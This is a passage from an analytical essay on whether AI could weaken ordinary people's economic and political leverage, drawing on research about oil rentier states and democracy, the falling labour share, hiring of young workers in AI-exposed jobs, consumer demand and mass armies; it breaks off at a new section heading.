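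AI companies also face political resistance. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* describes a campaign group, run by ordinary employees of the leading AI companies, that collects small donations to support limits on AI. It also quotes senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, who both think the companies have too much power.

In a book reviewed by Autor (2026), the economist Maximilian Kasy proposes putting AI under democratic control, including in workplaces and schools. He argues that people who want change need leverage over the profits of those who control AI. Fixed assets could provide this leverage, since a government that controls permits, electricity and taxes can threaten the profits of a company that can't move. But that threat also gives the company a reason to try to control the government.

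Boix therefore recommends changing how campaigns get their money. Under a scheme by Bruce Ackerman and Ian Ayres, each citizen would receive a fixed sum to give to candidates. Private donations would go through a blind trust, so candidates could not tell who had given what and donors could not easily buy favours. The scheme would not reduce lawmakers' need for technical advice. To write its own rules for AI, a government would also have to employ people who understood the technology, and it would compete for them with the companies it was trying to regulate.

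## Do rulers with income from oil share less?

Drago and Laine's prediction from oil states is about both money and power. Political scientists have mostly tested the prediction about power, by comparing levels of democracy in countries with and without oil. The amount of money rulers hand out varies enormously between oil states, so it is easier to study in particular places.

### Little tax and little representation

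The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) quotes his definition of it as a state that receives substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments". Oil exporters fit this definition well, but so do countries that live on foreign aid or canal fees. In 1987 Hazem Beblawi added that in a rentier state the money goes directly to the government, and only a few people help to produce it while everyone else spends it or hands it out.

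Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the political theory to a brief remark at the end of Mahdavy's essay. A government that can grow without taxing its citizens does not depend on them, and it has money to buy off pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers, including Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, reversed an old slogan to get "no representation without taxation".

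Suppose two governments each spend 100. One raises 90 by taxing its people, and the other raises 10 from its people and 90 from oil. If a tax strike halved what people paid, the first government would lose 45 and the oil state would lose 5. In the game described earlier, the people of the oil state have a low L.

Ross divides the theory into three parts. People who pay little tax have less reason to ask what happens to the money. Public jobs, subsidies and favours make them less inclined to demand a say. And a rich government can keep independent businesses and associations from forming, so that nobody is able to organise opposition. Ross cites the political scientist Jill Crystal, who found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to local merchants.

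Oil money also pays for repression. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the government of the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special presidential guard. Growth based on oil may also fail to create the educated, specialised workforce that could bargain with rulers.

On this theory, rulers with oil hand out money generously, as one way to avoid sharing power. The theory therefore doesn't support the idea that rulers who don't need workers will stop paying them, but it does support the fear that people who live on such payments will have little say.

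Some specialists doubt the link between tax and representation. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but had not led people to demand democracy.

### Comparing oil exporters with other countries

Ross tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Each state had a democracy score from 0 to 10, and Ross measured oil dependence as fuel exports divided by GDP. The analysis controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, and each state's democracy score five years earlier.

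Oil exporters were clearly less democratic. A state as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports came to about 45 per cent of the economy, lost about 1.5 points on the democracy scale. Exporters of other minerals showed a similar pattern. Exporters of food and other farm products did not, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and the money goes to them rather than the state.

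New oil also makes a country richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic, so the rise in income partly offsets oil's negative effect on democracy. A country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 has an economy of $16 billion. If it finds a field that earns $10 billion a year, oil becomes 38 per cent of a $26 billion economy, which lowers the country's democracy score by about 1.3 points. Average income rises to $1,300, which raises the score by about 0.4, for a net loss of about 0.9 points. If average income had started at $8,000, the same field would lower the score by less than 0.2 points.

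Ross then tested possible explanations for the effect. States that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, as the theory predicts, but controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 per cent. Controlling for government spending reduced it by 7 per cent, and for military spending by 6 per cent. This left most of the effect unexplained. These measures may be too crude to capture what oil money does, or oil exporters may differ from other countries in some way unrelated to oil.

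### Following one country over time

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo argued that unmeasured differences between countries explained earlier results linking oil to authoritarian rule. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before it found oil, so someone who compares it with Denmark may attribute to oil a political difference that is much older. Causation may also run the other way, because a dictator who ruins a country's other industries makes oil a larger share of its economy.

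Haber and Menaldo followed each country through time, using records from as early as 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, 8 tended to become less democratic as their resource income rose, 19 tended to become more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that resources had not made countries more authoritarian, and several of their calculations suggested a small benefit. Even Ross had reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was not statistically significant after allowing for fixed differences between countries.

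Andersen and Ross (2014) objected in *The Big Oil Change* that a country's own history cannot show what would have happened without oil. Two invented pairs of countries, scored from 0 to 100, show how each method can go wrong.

| | Score in 1975 | Score in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair A: oil country | 30 | 45 |
| Pair A: neighbour without oil | 30 | 70 |
| Pair B: oil country | 10 | 30 |
| Pair B: neighbour without oil | 50 | 70 |

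The change in the gap between the two countries in a pair is a better measure of oil's effect than the oil country's record alone or the gap in a single year. In pair A, the oil country became more democratic while it pumped oil, which on its own would suggest that oil did no harm. But it started level with its neighbour and ended 25 points behind. In pair B, the gap of 40 points in 2000 might suggest that oil did harm, but the gap was just as wide in 1975.

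Comparing a country with its own past also reveals little about how oil income and its form of government affect each other if neither changes much. Kuwait, for example, has had a ruling family and a large oil income for almost all of its history as an independent state.

Haber and Menaldo also compared oil producers with neighbours that had no such resources. Andersen and Ross repeated that test but allowed the effect of oil to change after 1980. The effect shifted against democracy in all four versions of the test, and the shift was statistically significant in three.

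### The nationalisations of the 1970s

Andersen and Ross chose 1980 because governments had by then taken over most of the profits from oil. Until the late 1960s, most of the profit from oil outside the West went to a handful of large foreign companies. Governments then renegotiated contracts or seized the companies' assets, with seizures peaking between 1973 and 1976. According to one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Oil prices also jumped twice in the 1970s. Rulers now had far more money and could spend it through state oil companies whose accounts few people saw.

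The table gives the chance that a country would become a democracy in a given year. Here, an oil producer is a country that produced more than $100 worth of oil per person.

| Years | Countries with little or no oil | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

The gap after 1980 is wider for countries that produced more than $500 worth per person. Their yearly chance was 0.74 per cent, against 3.51 per cent for everyone else. Over 22 years, that comes to about 15 per cent for the large producers and 54 per cent for the others.

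This would explain why Haber and Menaldo found no effect. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person until Mexico did in 1918, and only four did in 1949. If oil had no effect for 175 years and then lowered scores by 10 points for 30 years, the average effect over the whole period would be about 1.5 points.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In one of Andersen and Ross's calculations, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. When they dated the change to 1984 instead of 1980, the loss was 4.7 points. They think the nationalisations caused the change but say they cannot prove it, because the data on when each government took control are poor. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, by O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, tried other measures of democracy and found that the result for the years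 after 1980 was not robust.

### What happens when the oil declines

Countries that are running out of oil offer another test. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. The date of the peak depends on many separate oil fields, so rulers can't easily foresee or prepare for it.

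Before the peak, democracy in these countries followed the group's average trend. Afterwards it rose, and 15 years later scores were about 9 points out of 100 above that trend. The rise was about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980, and about 20 among the six largest producers in that group. Government revenue fell by about 10 per cent of national income within ten years. Pro-democracy protests increased and elections became more competitive. Repression did not increase, so the rulers were either unable or unwilling to crack down.

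This supports the idea that oil money had been holding democracy back, although something else that happened in the same years might explain the improvement. The improvement was modest compared with countries that had never had oil. The countries that peaked after 1980 had been falling steadily further behind that group before their peak, and they mostly stopped falling behind after it.

To separate cause from effect, Cassidy (2019), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, used the location of sedimentary basins, where oil can form, because rulers cannot affect it. Cassidy found that oil held back democracy and the state's ability to collect taxes, but raised income per person. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries that discovered oil with mixtures of similar countries that did not. Most of the 12 became less democratic in the long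 run than their comparison group, but countries with strong democracies before the discovery did not.

Smith and Waldner are the most sceptical of the recent reviewers about the resource curse. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic, and those in Africa and Southeast Asia have gone both ways. Smith and Waldner think that the curse, if there is one, is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They suspect that the comparison is biased even there, because a small sheikhdom without oil was more likely to end up as part of a larger neighbour, so there is no poor equivalent of Qatar to compare it with. They also think oil may have helped some new democracies to last. Karl made a similar argument about Venezuela, where oil money supported a stable democracy for decades.

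The newest test is Guyana, a country of about 800,000 people where ExxonMobil found vast offshore deposits in 2015. Oil already supplies over 37 per cent of government revenue. In *Ballots over Barrels* (2026), Swenson and Schmoll argue that ethnic division and a winner-takes-all electoral system, not oil, caused the country's political troubles. After losing a confidence vote in 2018, the government delayed the election for over a year, lost it, and then refused to leave for five months. All this began before oil production did, and Guyana has a long history of disputed elections between parties that represent different ethnic groups. Their case is persuasive for the events of 2018 to 2020 but less informative about the long run, because Guyana has had large oil revenues for only a few years and the effects that Andersen and Ross describe build up slowly.

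The studies together make it likely that oil has helped some autocrats stay in power since the 1970s. They give little reason to think that it destroys established democracies.

### Norway, Alaska, Kuwait and Equatorial Guinea

Whether people get money from oil is a separate matter, and the table shows how widely four places with large oil incomes differ.

| | What the public gets | Who gets it | Who can change it |
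|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Services and pensions, supported by a fund that can pay out about $9,000 per person a year | Residents | An elected parliament |
| Alaska | A cash dividend, $1,000 in 2025 | Nearly everyone who has lived there for a full calendar year | An elected legislature and governor |
| Kuwait | State jobs, free health care, cheap power and no income tax | Citizens, about three in ten residents | The emir |
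| Equatorial Guinea | Very little | Mainly the president's circle | The president |

Norway had been electing a parliament for more than 150 years when it found oil in 1969. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent and puts the state's oil income into its oil fund. Since 2001, governments have aimed to spend only the fund's expected return, which they now estimate at 3 per cent a year. The fund holds more than $300,000 per person, so that return is about $9,000 per person a year.

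Norwegians also pay income tax and a 25 per cent sales tax, so the government still depends on their work. Norway has a lot of oil but never became a rentier state, so it is weak evidence about what a government would do if it stopped needing its workers. It is good evidence that voters can decide to save a windfall.

Alaska came closer to becoming a rentier state. Its voters amended the constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund, and the state abolished its personal income tax in 1980. Alaska first planned to pay larger dividends to people who had lived there longer, but the US Supreme Court struck this down in 1982. The state then paid every eligible resident, including children, $1,000.

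For more than thirty years the dividend followed a formula based on the fund's earnings, and politicians were afraid to change it. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80 per cent of voters opposed using some of the earnings to run the government. But oil revenue collapsed after 2014, and in 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so people received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators could set the amount like any other spending, and they have usually set it well below the formula since. The 2025 dividend was the same dollar amount as the first one in 1982, but bought less than a third as much.

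Alaskans could still vote, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised to restore the full dividend. He could not get it through the legislature, which also had to pay for schools and did not want to bring back an income tax. A cut in the dividend is much harder on the poor than an income tax would be. Losing $1,000 per person takes 10 per cent of the income of a family of four earning $40,000, but only 1 per cent if the family earns $400,000. Alaska's experience suggests that elections can protect a payment for a long time but not indefinitely, especially when better-off voters would have to pay tax to keep it.

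Kuwait is much more generous to its citizens. Most Kuwaitis with jobs work for the state. In January 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, the emir announced a gift of 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) to every citizen and free basic foods for more than a year. Kuwait also had an elected parliament that often questioned ministers, but the emir suspended it in May 2024. Qatar held its only national legislative election in 2021 and abolished such elections after a referendum in 2024.

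Kuwait has about 1.5 million citizens among nearly 5 million residents. Most of the rest are migrant workers, who hold most private-sector jobs and have almost no chance of becoming citizens. In Qatar, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners. These countries need workers but can replace any one of them with someone from abroad, and a worker who complains may have to go home.

Kuwaitis have a financial reason to keep benefits limited to citizens. If Kuwait spent $30 billion a year on benefits (an invented figure), each citizen would receive $20,000. If all residents shared the money, each would receive $6,000. The government can also reduce the number of citizens. Since 2024 it has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had become citizens through marriage, and they lost their claim to the benefits as well.

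President Teodoro Obiang took power in Equatorial Guinea in 1979, long before the country began exporting oil on a large scale in the 1990s. By 2006 the country's average income was higher on paper than that of several European countries, yet a household survey that year found about 77 per cent of people below the national poverty line. In 2017 a Paris court convicted Obiang's son, the vice-president, of embezzling public money and spending it in France. This case fits Silve's model well, in which an elite keeps its wealth abroad and everyone else is stuck at home.

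Neither Kuwait's rulers nor Obiang needed their citizens' taxes, but only Kuwait's rulers shared much of the oil income. One explanation is that they faced a threat like the one Eibl and Hertog found in Oman. Kuwait's ruling family has had to worry about an active parliament and about Iraq, which claimed the country in 1961 and invaded it in 1990. Obiang has had fewer rivals to buy off. Whatever the average effect of declining oil on rulers, it had not removed him by 2025, about twenty years after Equatorial Guinea's oil production peaked.

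### How income from AI would differ

Kuwait's citizens are perhaps the closest existing parallel to people whose work AI has replaced. Foreign workers do most of the labour, and citizens live well on money that their own work does little to produce. Like Oman, Kuwait pays its people generously without needing their taxes.

Some people could be left out of the gains from AI, as migrants in Kuwait are left out of much of the oil income. If the American government taxed AI companies to pay a dividend, the money would go to Americans. A call-centre worker in Manila who lost a job to those companies' software would get nothing and could not vote in American elections to change that. Politicians would also have to decide whether recent immigrants to the United States qualified, and voters would each get more if those immigrants were excluded.

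Norway's record is a reason to set the rules before the money arrives. Proposals for public funds that would hold shares in AI companies are based on this idea. Alaska set its rules early too, but its legislators could still change the payment by an ordinary vote.

Oil and AI differ in several ways that make the comparison less reliable, and the most important may be who collects the profit. Governments own most of the world's oil, but private companies own the leading AI systems, much as foreign companies controlled most oil outside the West until the 1970s. Andersen and Ross found no sign that oil held back democracy in those years. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would depend on their owners, who could demand something in return. It would be more like Kuwait's rulers when they still needed the merchants. But the owners would be few, and the government would have little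 reason to listen to most other citizens. If governments instead took over the companies, they would be in the position that oil rulers reached in the 1970s.

Competition between developers could also erode the profits from AI. Oil exporters have limited competition through OPEC, which restricts output to keep prices up, and new competitors can't create oil fields. If AI profits fell, governments would have less to share and rulers would have less to spend on staying in power.

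Norway can tax oil profits at 78 per cent without the oil fields moving abroad. A tax that high would be harder to impose on software and shares, which are easier to move. Oil producers have tended to become more democratic when their oil ran out, but income from AI does not depend on a finite deposit.

Finally, rulers with oil income still have to pay people to work for them, and those people can refuse. In the autumn of 1978, Iran's shah had a large oil income and a powerful army. Oil workers went on strike, and production fell to a fraction of its usual level. Soldiers began to desert, and the shah left the country in January 1979. Smith and Waldner quote the sociologist Theda Skocpol's observation that the shah "did not rule through, or in alliance with, any independent social class". His money had not bought enough loyalty to make up for that. A ruler with software that could run the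 wells and watch the streets would have much less to fear from a strike.

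## How much do owners and rulers still need workers, customers and soldiers?

No ruler yet has software that can run the oil wells and watch the streets, and in late 2026 firms still pay people to do most kinds of work. Nobody publishes a figure for what owners and rulers would lose if people stopped working, buying or serving as soldiers, so we have to infer it from pay, hiring and what machines can do without human help.

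### The falling labour share

In the third quarter of 2026, American workers received 52.7 per cent of the output of businesses outside farming, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947. It averaged 62.4 per cent in the 1980s and has averaged 55.5 per cent since the start of 2020, according to S&P Global (2026).

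The Commerce Department's figure is lower still, with pay and benefits at 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, and 2026 may become the first year since 1929 in which less than half of American income went to workers, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This measure excludes self-employed people's earnings and counts the rental value of owner-occupied homes as income.

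Workers' share of income began falling long before generative AI. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) dates the decline to the early 2000s, after decades in which the share stayed near 63 per cent. The fall of 1.6 percentage points since the pandemic followed much the same course as in earlier recoveries. Like the two before it, it came from within industries rather than from output moving towards industries that employ few people. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the economist Gregory Daco thinks the recent gains in productivity also predate AI. Economists have blamed the decline in workers' share on older technology, the growth of very large firms and higher mark-ups, among other causes.

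Owners have not necessarily gained everything that workers lost. *The false panic over workers' declining share of income*, from the technology think tank ITIF, notes that national income has many categories besides wages and corporate profits. Phillips (2026) writes in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that labour's bargaining position has worsened markedly in the past five years. That may be right, but the labour share cannot confirm it, because it measures what employers pay workers, not what employers would lose without them.

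### What a strike would cost

Suppose a firm takes in 100 a year, pays 50 in wages and keeps 50. If a year-long strike stopped all its work, it would lose the 50 it keeps. Now suppose the firm buys software that could bring in half its usual sales during a strike and would cost 10 to run. It would take in 50, spend 10 and keep 40, so the strike would cost it only 10. The firm has not dismissed anyone and the unemployment rate is the same, but the most its staff could win by threatening to strike has fallen from 50 to 10.

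A few people can also have great leverage when unemployment is high. If a firm dismissed 95 of its 100 employees, and only the other five knew how to restart its systems, those five could bring it to a halt, while the 95 would have no leverage over it.

In 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. Their skills took years to learn, but supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who stayed at work kept most flights going, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 strikers. When Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, the studios had no other way to get scripts of the quality they wanted, and the writers won higher pay and limits on how studios could use AI.

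### Higher wages with less leverage

Wages can rise while the labour share falls, because the average hourly wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour. If output per hour is 100 and the labour share is 60 per cent, the wage is 60. If automation cuts the share to 55 per cent and raises output per hour to 115, the wage rises to just over 63.

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share of income that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When the actual share is above that level, automation that lowers it will raise wages. They estimate that the share is above that level in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, and that in the United States, reducing it by 1 per cent (from 60 to 59.4 per cent of income, for example)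 would raise the average wage by about 2.4 per cent. They attribute about 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

They assume that the share falls because technology improves or capital grows. If it falls because firms gain market power, they expect wages to fall too. Their fitted equation explains less than a quarter of the variation in the American data, so the direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, real hourly pay in the United States rose 0.7 per cent while output per hour rose 2.4 per cent.

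An invented economy shows how this could affect bargaining power. Its output is 100 × (0.5√K + 0.5√N)², where K is the stock of machines and N is the number of workers. Both start at 1, and competition sets wages. The stock of machines then grows ninefold while the number of workers stays the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 400 |
| Wages | 50 | 100 |
| Owners' income | 50 | 300 |
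| Labour share | 50% | 25% |
| Output if everybody stopped work | 25 | 225 |
| Owners' loss if everybody stopped work | 25 | 75 |

Wages double, and a general strike would cost owners three times as much as before. Workers would be in a better position to win a fixed sum, such as a basic income of 30, but they would have less power over how income is divided. Their wages plus everything they could extract by threatening to strike would fall from 75 per cent of output to 44 per cent (175 out of 400). A strike would take a quarter of owners' income, down from half.

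This result depends on how easily machines can replace people, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. In the invented economy it is 2. Autor and Kausik estimate 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other countries. When the value is below 1, this kind of model produces nothing without workers, however many machines there are. So past automation could lower workers' share of income and still leave them indispensable. The data end in 2019 for the United States and by 2021 elsewhere, so they don't show whether AI is pushing the elasticity above 1. Autor and Kausik warn that even if wages rise, workers who own little capital may face political dangers like those of the resource curse.

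### Hiring in work exposed to AI

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that use ADP's payroll service. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew about 6 per cent overall and about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. They found no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

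Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in exposed work is therefore 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other occupations (89/110 = 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Firms have mostly hired fewer beginners instead of dismissing existing ones. The losses are in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at knowledge people can write down and teach, and worse at what they learn by practice.

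They do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and some of the differences between occupations predate ChatGPT. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Iscenko and Millet in which job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, which fits rising interest rates better than AI. But the gap in the payroll data kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so they are unlikely to explain all of it.

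Research on new graduates is similarly divided. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) rated each college major's exposure to AI by the jobs its graduates took before generative AI spread. They report that among graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because these graduates moved to lower-paying sectors. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that AI does not appear to be driving the weak market for young graduates. Both could be right if a weak market has hurt all graduates and AI has hurt some of them more.

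Studies disagree about whether AI is affecting jobs or pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find fewer jobs for the young and little change in base pay. By contrast, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found that real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in highly exposed occupations, with no detectable loss of jobs. The largest falls were among low-paid service workers, whose pay had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so the end of that surge may explain part of the result. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

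National figures could fail to show a good deal of replacement inside firms. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) finds firms moving money from labour to AI, with an implied saving of 20 to 25 times, but notes that total demand for workers could still rise if firms need more people to deploy and maintain the systems. In the model in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026), adopting AI takes tasks away from particular kinds of worker but also makes the whole firm more productive, which can increase its demand for all workers.

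When firms hire fewer beginners, workers lose power without any open conflict, because people who were never hired cannot strike. Experienced staff may gain power for a time, because a firm that trains few successors depends more on them. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI’s economic peril to democracy*, want governments to encourage unions and to give workers a say in how their employers use technology, especially in white-collar fields. Those unions would be strongest while experienced staff are still hard to replace.

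### What agents and robots do without help

The companies that build AI have the most practice in using it. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, had completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users.

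A project usually needs many such tasks to go right. If it had five in a row, and agents had an independent 46 per cent chance of succeeding at each, they would finish about 2 per cent of projects without help. At 79 per cent they would finish 31 per cent, and at 95 per cent they would finish 77 per cent. A strike by the company's researchers would therefore still be very costly. But the company's need for them could fall slowly at first and then quickly, as agents became reliable enough to complete whole projects.

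Nearly all of this work happens on a computer. Physical work is changing more slowly. American manufacturers produced 0.1 per cent less per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and their productivity has grown by only 0.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019. If robots were replacing large numbers of factory workers, output per hour should be growing much faster. Robots are common where the work is repetitive and the surroundings are controlled. Factories around the world installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Amazon put its millionth robot to work in 2025 and still had about 1.5 million employees. Cleaning a hospital room or repairing an old house is much harder to automate, because each job is a little different.

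Electricians, nurses and lorry drivers could therefore keep their leverage after many office workers have lost theirs, but it is unclear whether they would use it on the office workers' behalf.

### Do owners need customers?

Workers are also customers, so owners who replace them may lose sales. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models this old argument. In the model, people buy one of each good, in order from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. Anyone can make a good by an old, expensive method. Each good also has an owner, who can use a modern method that costs less per item but needs a team of skilled staff, so it is profitable only if enough people buy the good.

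AI then replaces the skilled staff. Each owner saves on salaries, but the skilled staff were the customers for luxuries. Every worker now earns the unskilled wage. Owners who sell necessities keep all their customers and have lower costs, while owners who sell luxuries lose their customers.

A tax on profits, paid out equally to everyone, can bring the market back. If w is the wage, a the cost of the old method (which is also the price), b the cost of the new one and t the tax rate, the number of goods people can afford is

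n = w / (a(1 − t) + bt)

The payments let people buy more goods, which creates more profit to tax and so increases the payments again. One example uses w = 10, a = 1 and b = 0.5.

| | No tax | Tax of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to each person | 0 | 3.33 |
| Goods each person can afford | 10 | 13.33 |
| Profit per person on the 8th good | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Profit per person on the 13th good | 0 | 0.25 |
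| Profit per person, all owners together | 5.00 | 3.33 |

The owner of the 13th good wants a tax, but the owner of the 8th does not. If the owner of the 13th good controlled the government, it would set the rate at about 46 per cent, just high enough for people to afford that good. But if all owners compete to influence politicians with money, the policy with the highest total profit wins, which is no tax, because producers of necessities can outbid producers of luxuries.

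Owners could instead block AI and keep paying skilled staff, which Saint-Paul calls post-Fordism, after Henry Ford's policy of high wages. A luxury producer that controlled the government would choose this if the state could not collect enough tax to restore the producer's market. When owners compete through lobbying, they block AI only if they expect high taxes once it arrives, so the prospect of generous payments would turn them against the technology.

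Owners in the model need customers, but under lobbying they still share nothing. The model gives each owner a single product. A real shareholder with a stake in every company would care about total profit, and so would also prefer no tax. A single employer also has little reason to raise wages on its own. If it paid its staff 100 more and they spent 2 of that on its products, it would recover only part of the 2.

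Saint-Paul assumes that there are so few owners that their purchases hardly affect demand for any one good. Drago and Laine respond to the argument that owners need workers as customers by saying that companies can sell to each other, to rich people and to the state. Suppose AI moves 10 units of income from workers, who would have spent 9, to owners, who spend 3. Shops lose 6 in sales. If owners invest that 6 in data centres, or lend it to a government that buys weapons, total spending stays the same, but the economy produces fewer café meals and cars and more chips and rockets.

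The change would still hurt many existing owners. Moody's Analytics estimated in 2025 that the highest-earning tenth of Americans did nearly half of all consumer spending. Most of these people earn salaries, often from office work that AI is increasingly able to do. Firms that sell them homes, holidays and cars have a strong interest in them keeping their incomes.

Owners' interest in keeping up sales gives customers little leverage. Customers can threaten a boycott, but they cannot boycott food for long, and people who have lost their income have no spending to withhold. Owners who fear falling sales may support transfers, but they may stop once they find other buyers.

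### Soldiers, taxes and the vote

Governments have offered ordinary people the most when they needed them to fight. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7 per cent in 1913 to 77 per cent in 1918, and Britain's rose from about 8 per cent in 1914 to more than 50 per cent by the end of the war. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2016), which follows taxes on income and inheritance in twenty countries over two centuries, finds that taxes rose more in countries that raised mass armies than in neutral ones. Other pressures, such as the growth of socialist parties, were also pushing taxes up, but they affected neutral countries too, so the extra rise is more likely to come from the war.

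Some voting laws explicitly linked the vote to military service. In 1917, Canada gave the federal vote to the wives, mothers and sisters of soldiers serving overseas, a year before it gave the vote to women in general. Britain's 1918 reform gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30, increasing the electorate from about 8 million to about 21 million. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds for Vietnam.

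Needing soldiers gave rulers a reason to make concessions, but rulers with a strong enough police force could refuse. The Soviet Union conscripted millions without holding a free election. Some concessions also came in peacetime, as when New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893.

Scheve and Stasavage think taxes on the rich rose out of fairness to those who fought. If they are right, the end of mass armies removed a moral argument for those taxes as well as the threat soldiers could use to demand them. People who lost their work to AI might make a similar claim to compensation, but it would probably be harder to win without a war to unite the public behind it.

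The need for mass armies began to fall long before modern AI. In 1945 the United States had about 12 million people in uniform, nearly 9 per cent of its population. It now has about 1.3 million on active duty, or 0.4 per cent. This decline fits Onorato and colleagues' explanation that precise long-range weapons reduced the need for mass armies. They found little evidence that the French Revolution, which many historians credit with creating the mass army, was a turning point in army size.

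The war in Ukraine suggests that the need for soldiers could grow again, since two large states fighting for territory still need very many people, even with cheap unmanned weapons. In early 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine's forces numbered about 880,000. In 2024 the government had lowered the minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25 because it was short of men. Ukrainian officials say that drones now cause most of the casualties, but drones need pilots, mechanics and drivers, and infantry still have to hold the ground.

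Keeping a population under control takes far fewer people, and one commander's refusal does a ruler little harm if others will obey. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government imprisoned him and used other troops.

A smaller army also lets a ruler be more selective about whom to recruit. If 5 per cent of adults firmly support the ruler, an army that needs 10 per cent of adults must include many people who may refuse to fire on their neighbours, while one that needs only 1 per cent can consist entirely of supporters. AI that let a small force do the work of a large one would therefore make mutiny less likely, even if the ruler still needed some soldiers.

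### Which need is falling fastest

Rulers' need for ordinary people as soldiers has fallen furthest since 1945, but most of that decline happened decades ago. Employers' need for beginners in office work is falling fastest now. The shortfall in young people's employment grew from 15 to 19 per cent in about a year, and several kinds of data show that young people in work exposed to AI are doing worse. How much of this is due to AI is much less certain.

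There is little sign so far that owners need workers as a whole much less than before. Employment has grown, and AI agents still fail at many of the tasks their developers give them. But payroll data record only what firms have already done, and OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate in seven months, so workers could lose leverage well before employment falls. Owners' need for customers is the hardest to judge. Investment in AI can replace some consumer spending, but nobody knows how far an economy could keep growing while most people bought less.

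## What can leave: people, profits, models and data centres

Owners' bargaining power depends on E, what they would get by leaving, which depends on what they must take with them. Reports of tax flight often mix up different events. When a billionaire moves from London to Dubai, Britain loses a taxpayer. When a company transfers its patents to an Irish subsidiary, the taxable profit moves while the staff and customers stay. When an executive says the company may pull out, nothing has moved, but ministers may still change the law in response.

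### Wealthy people in Scandinavia

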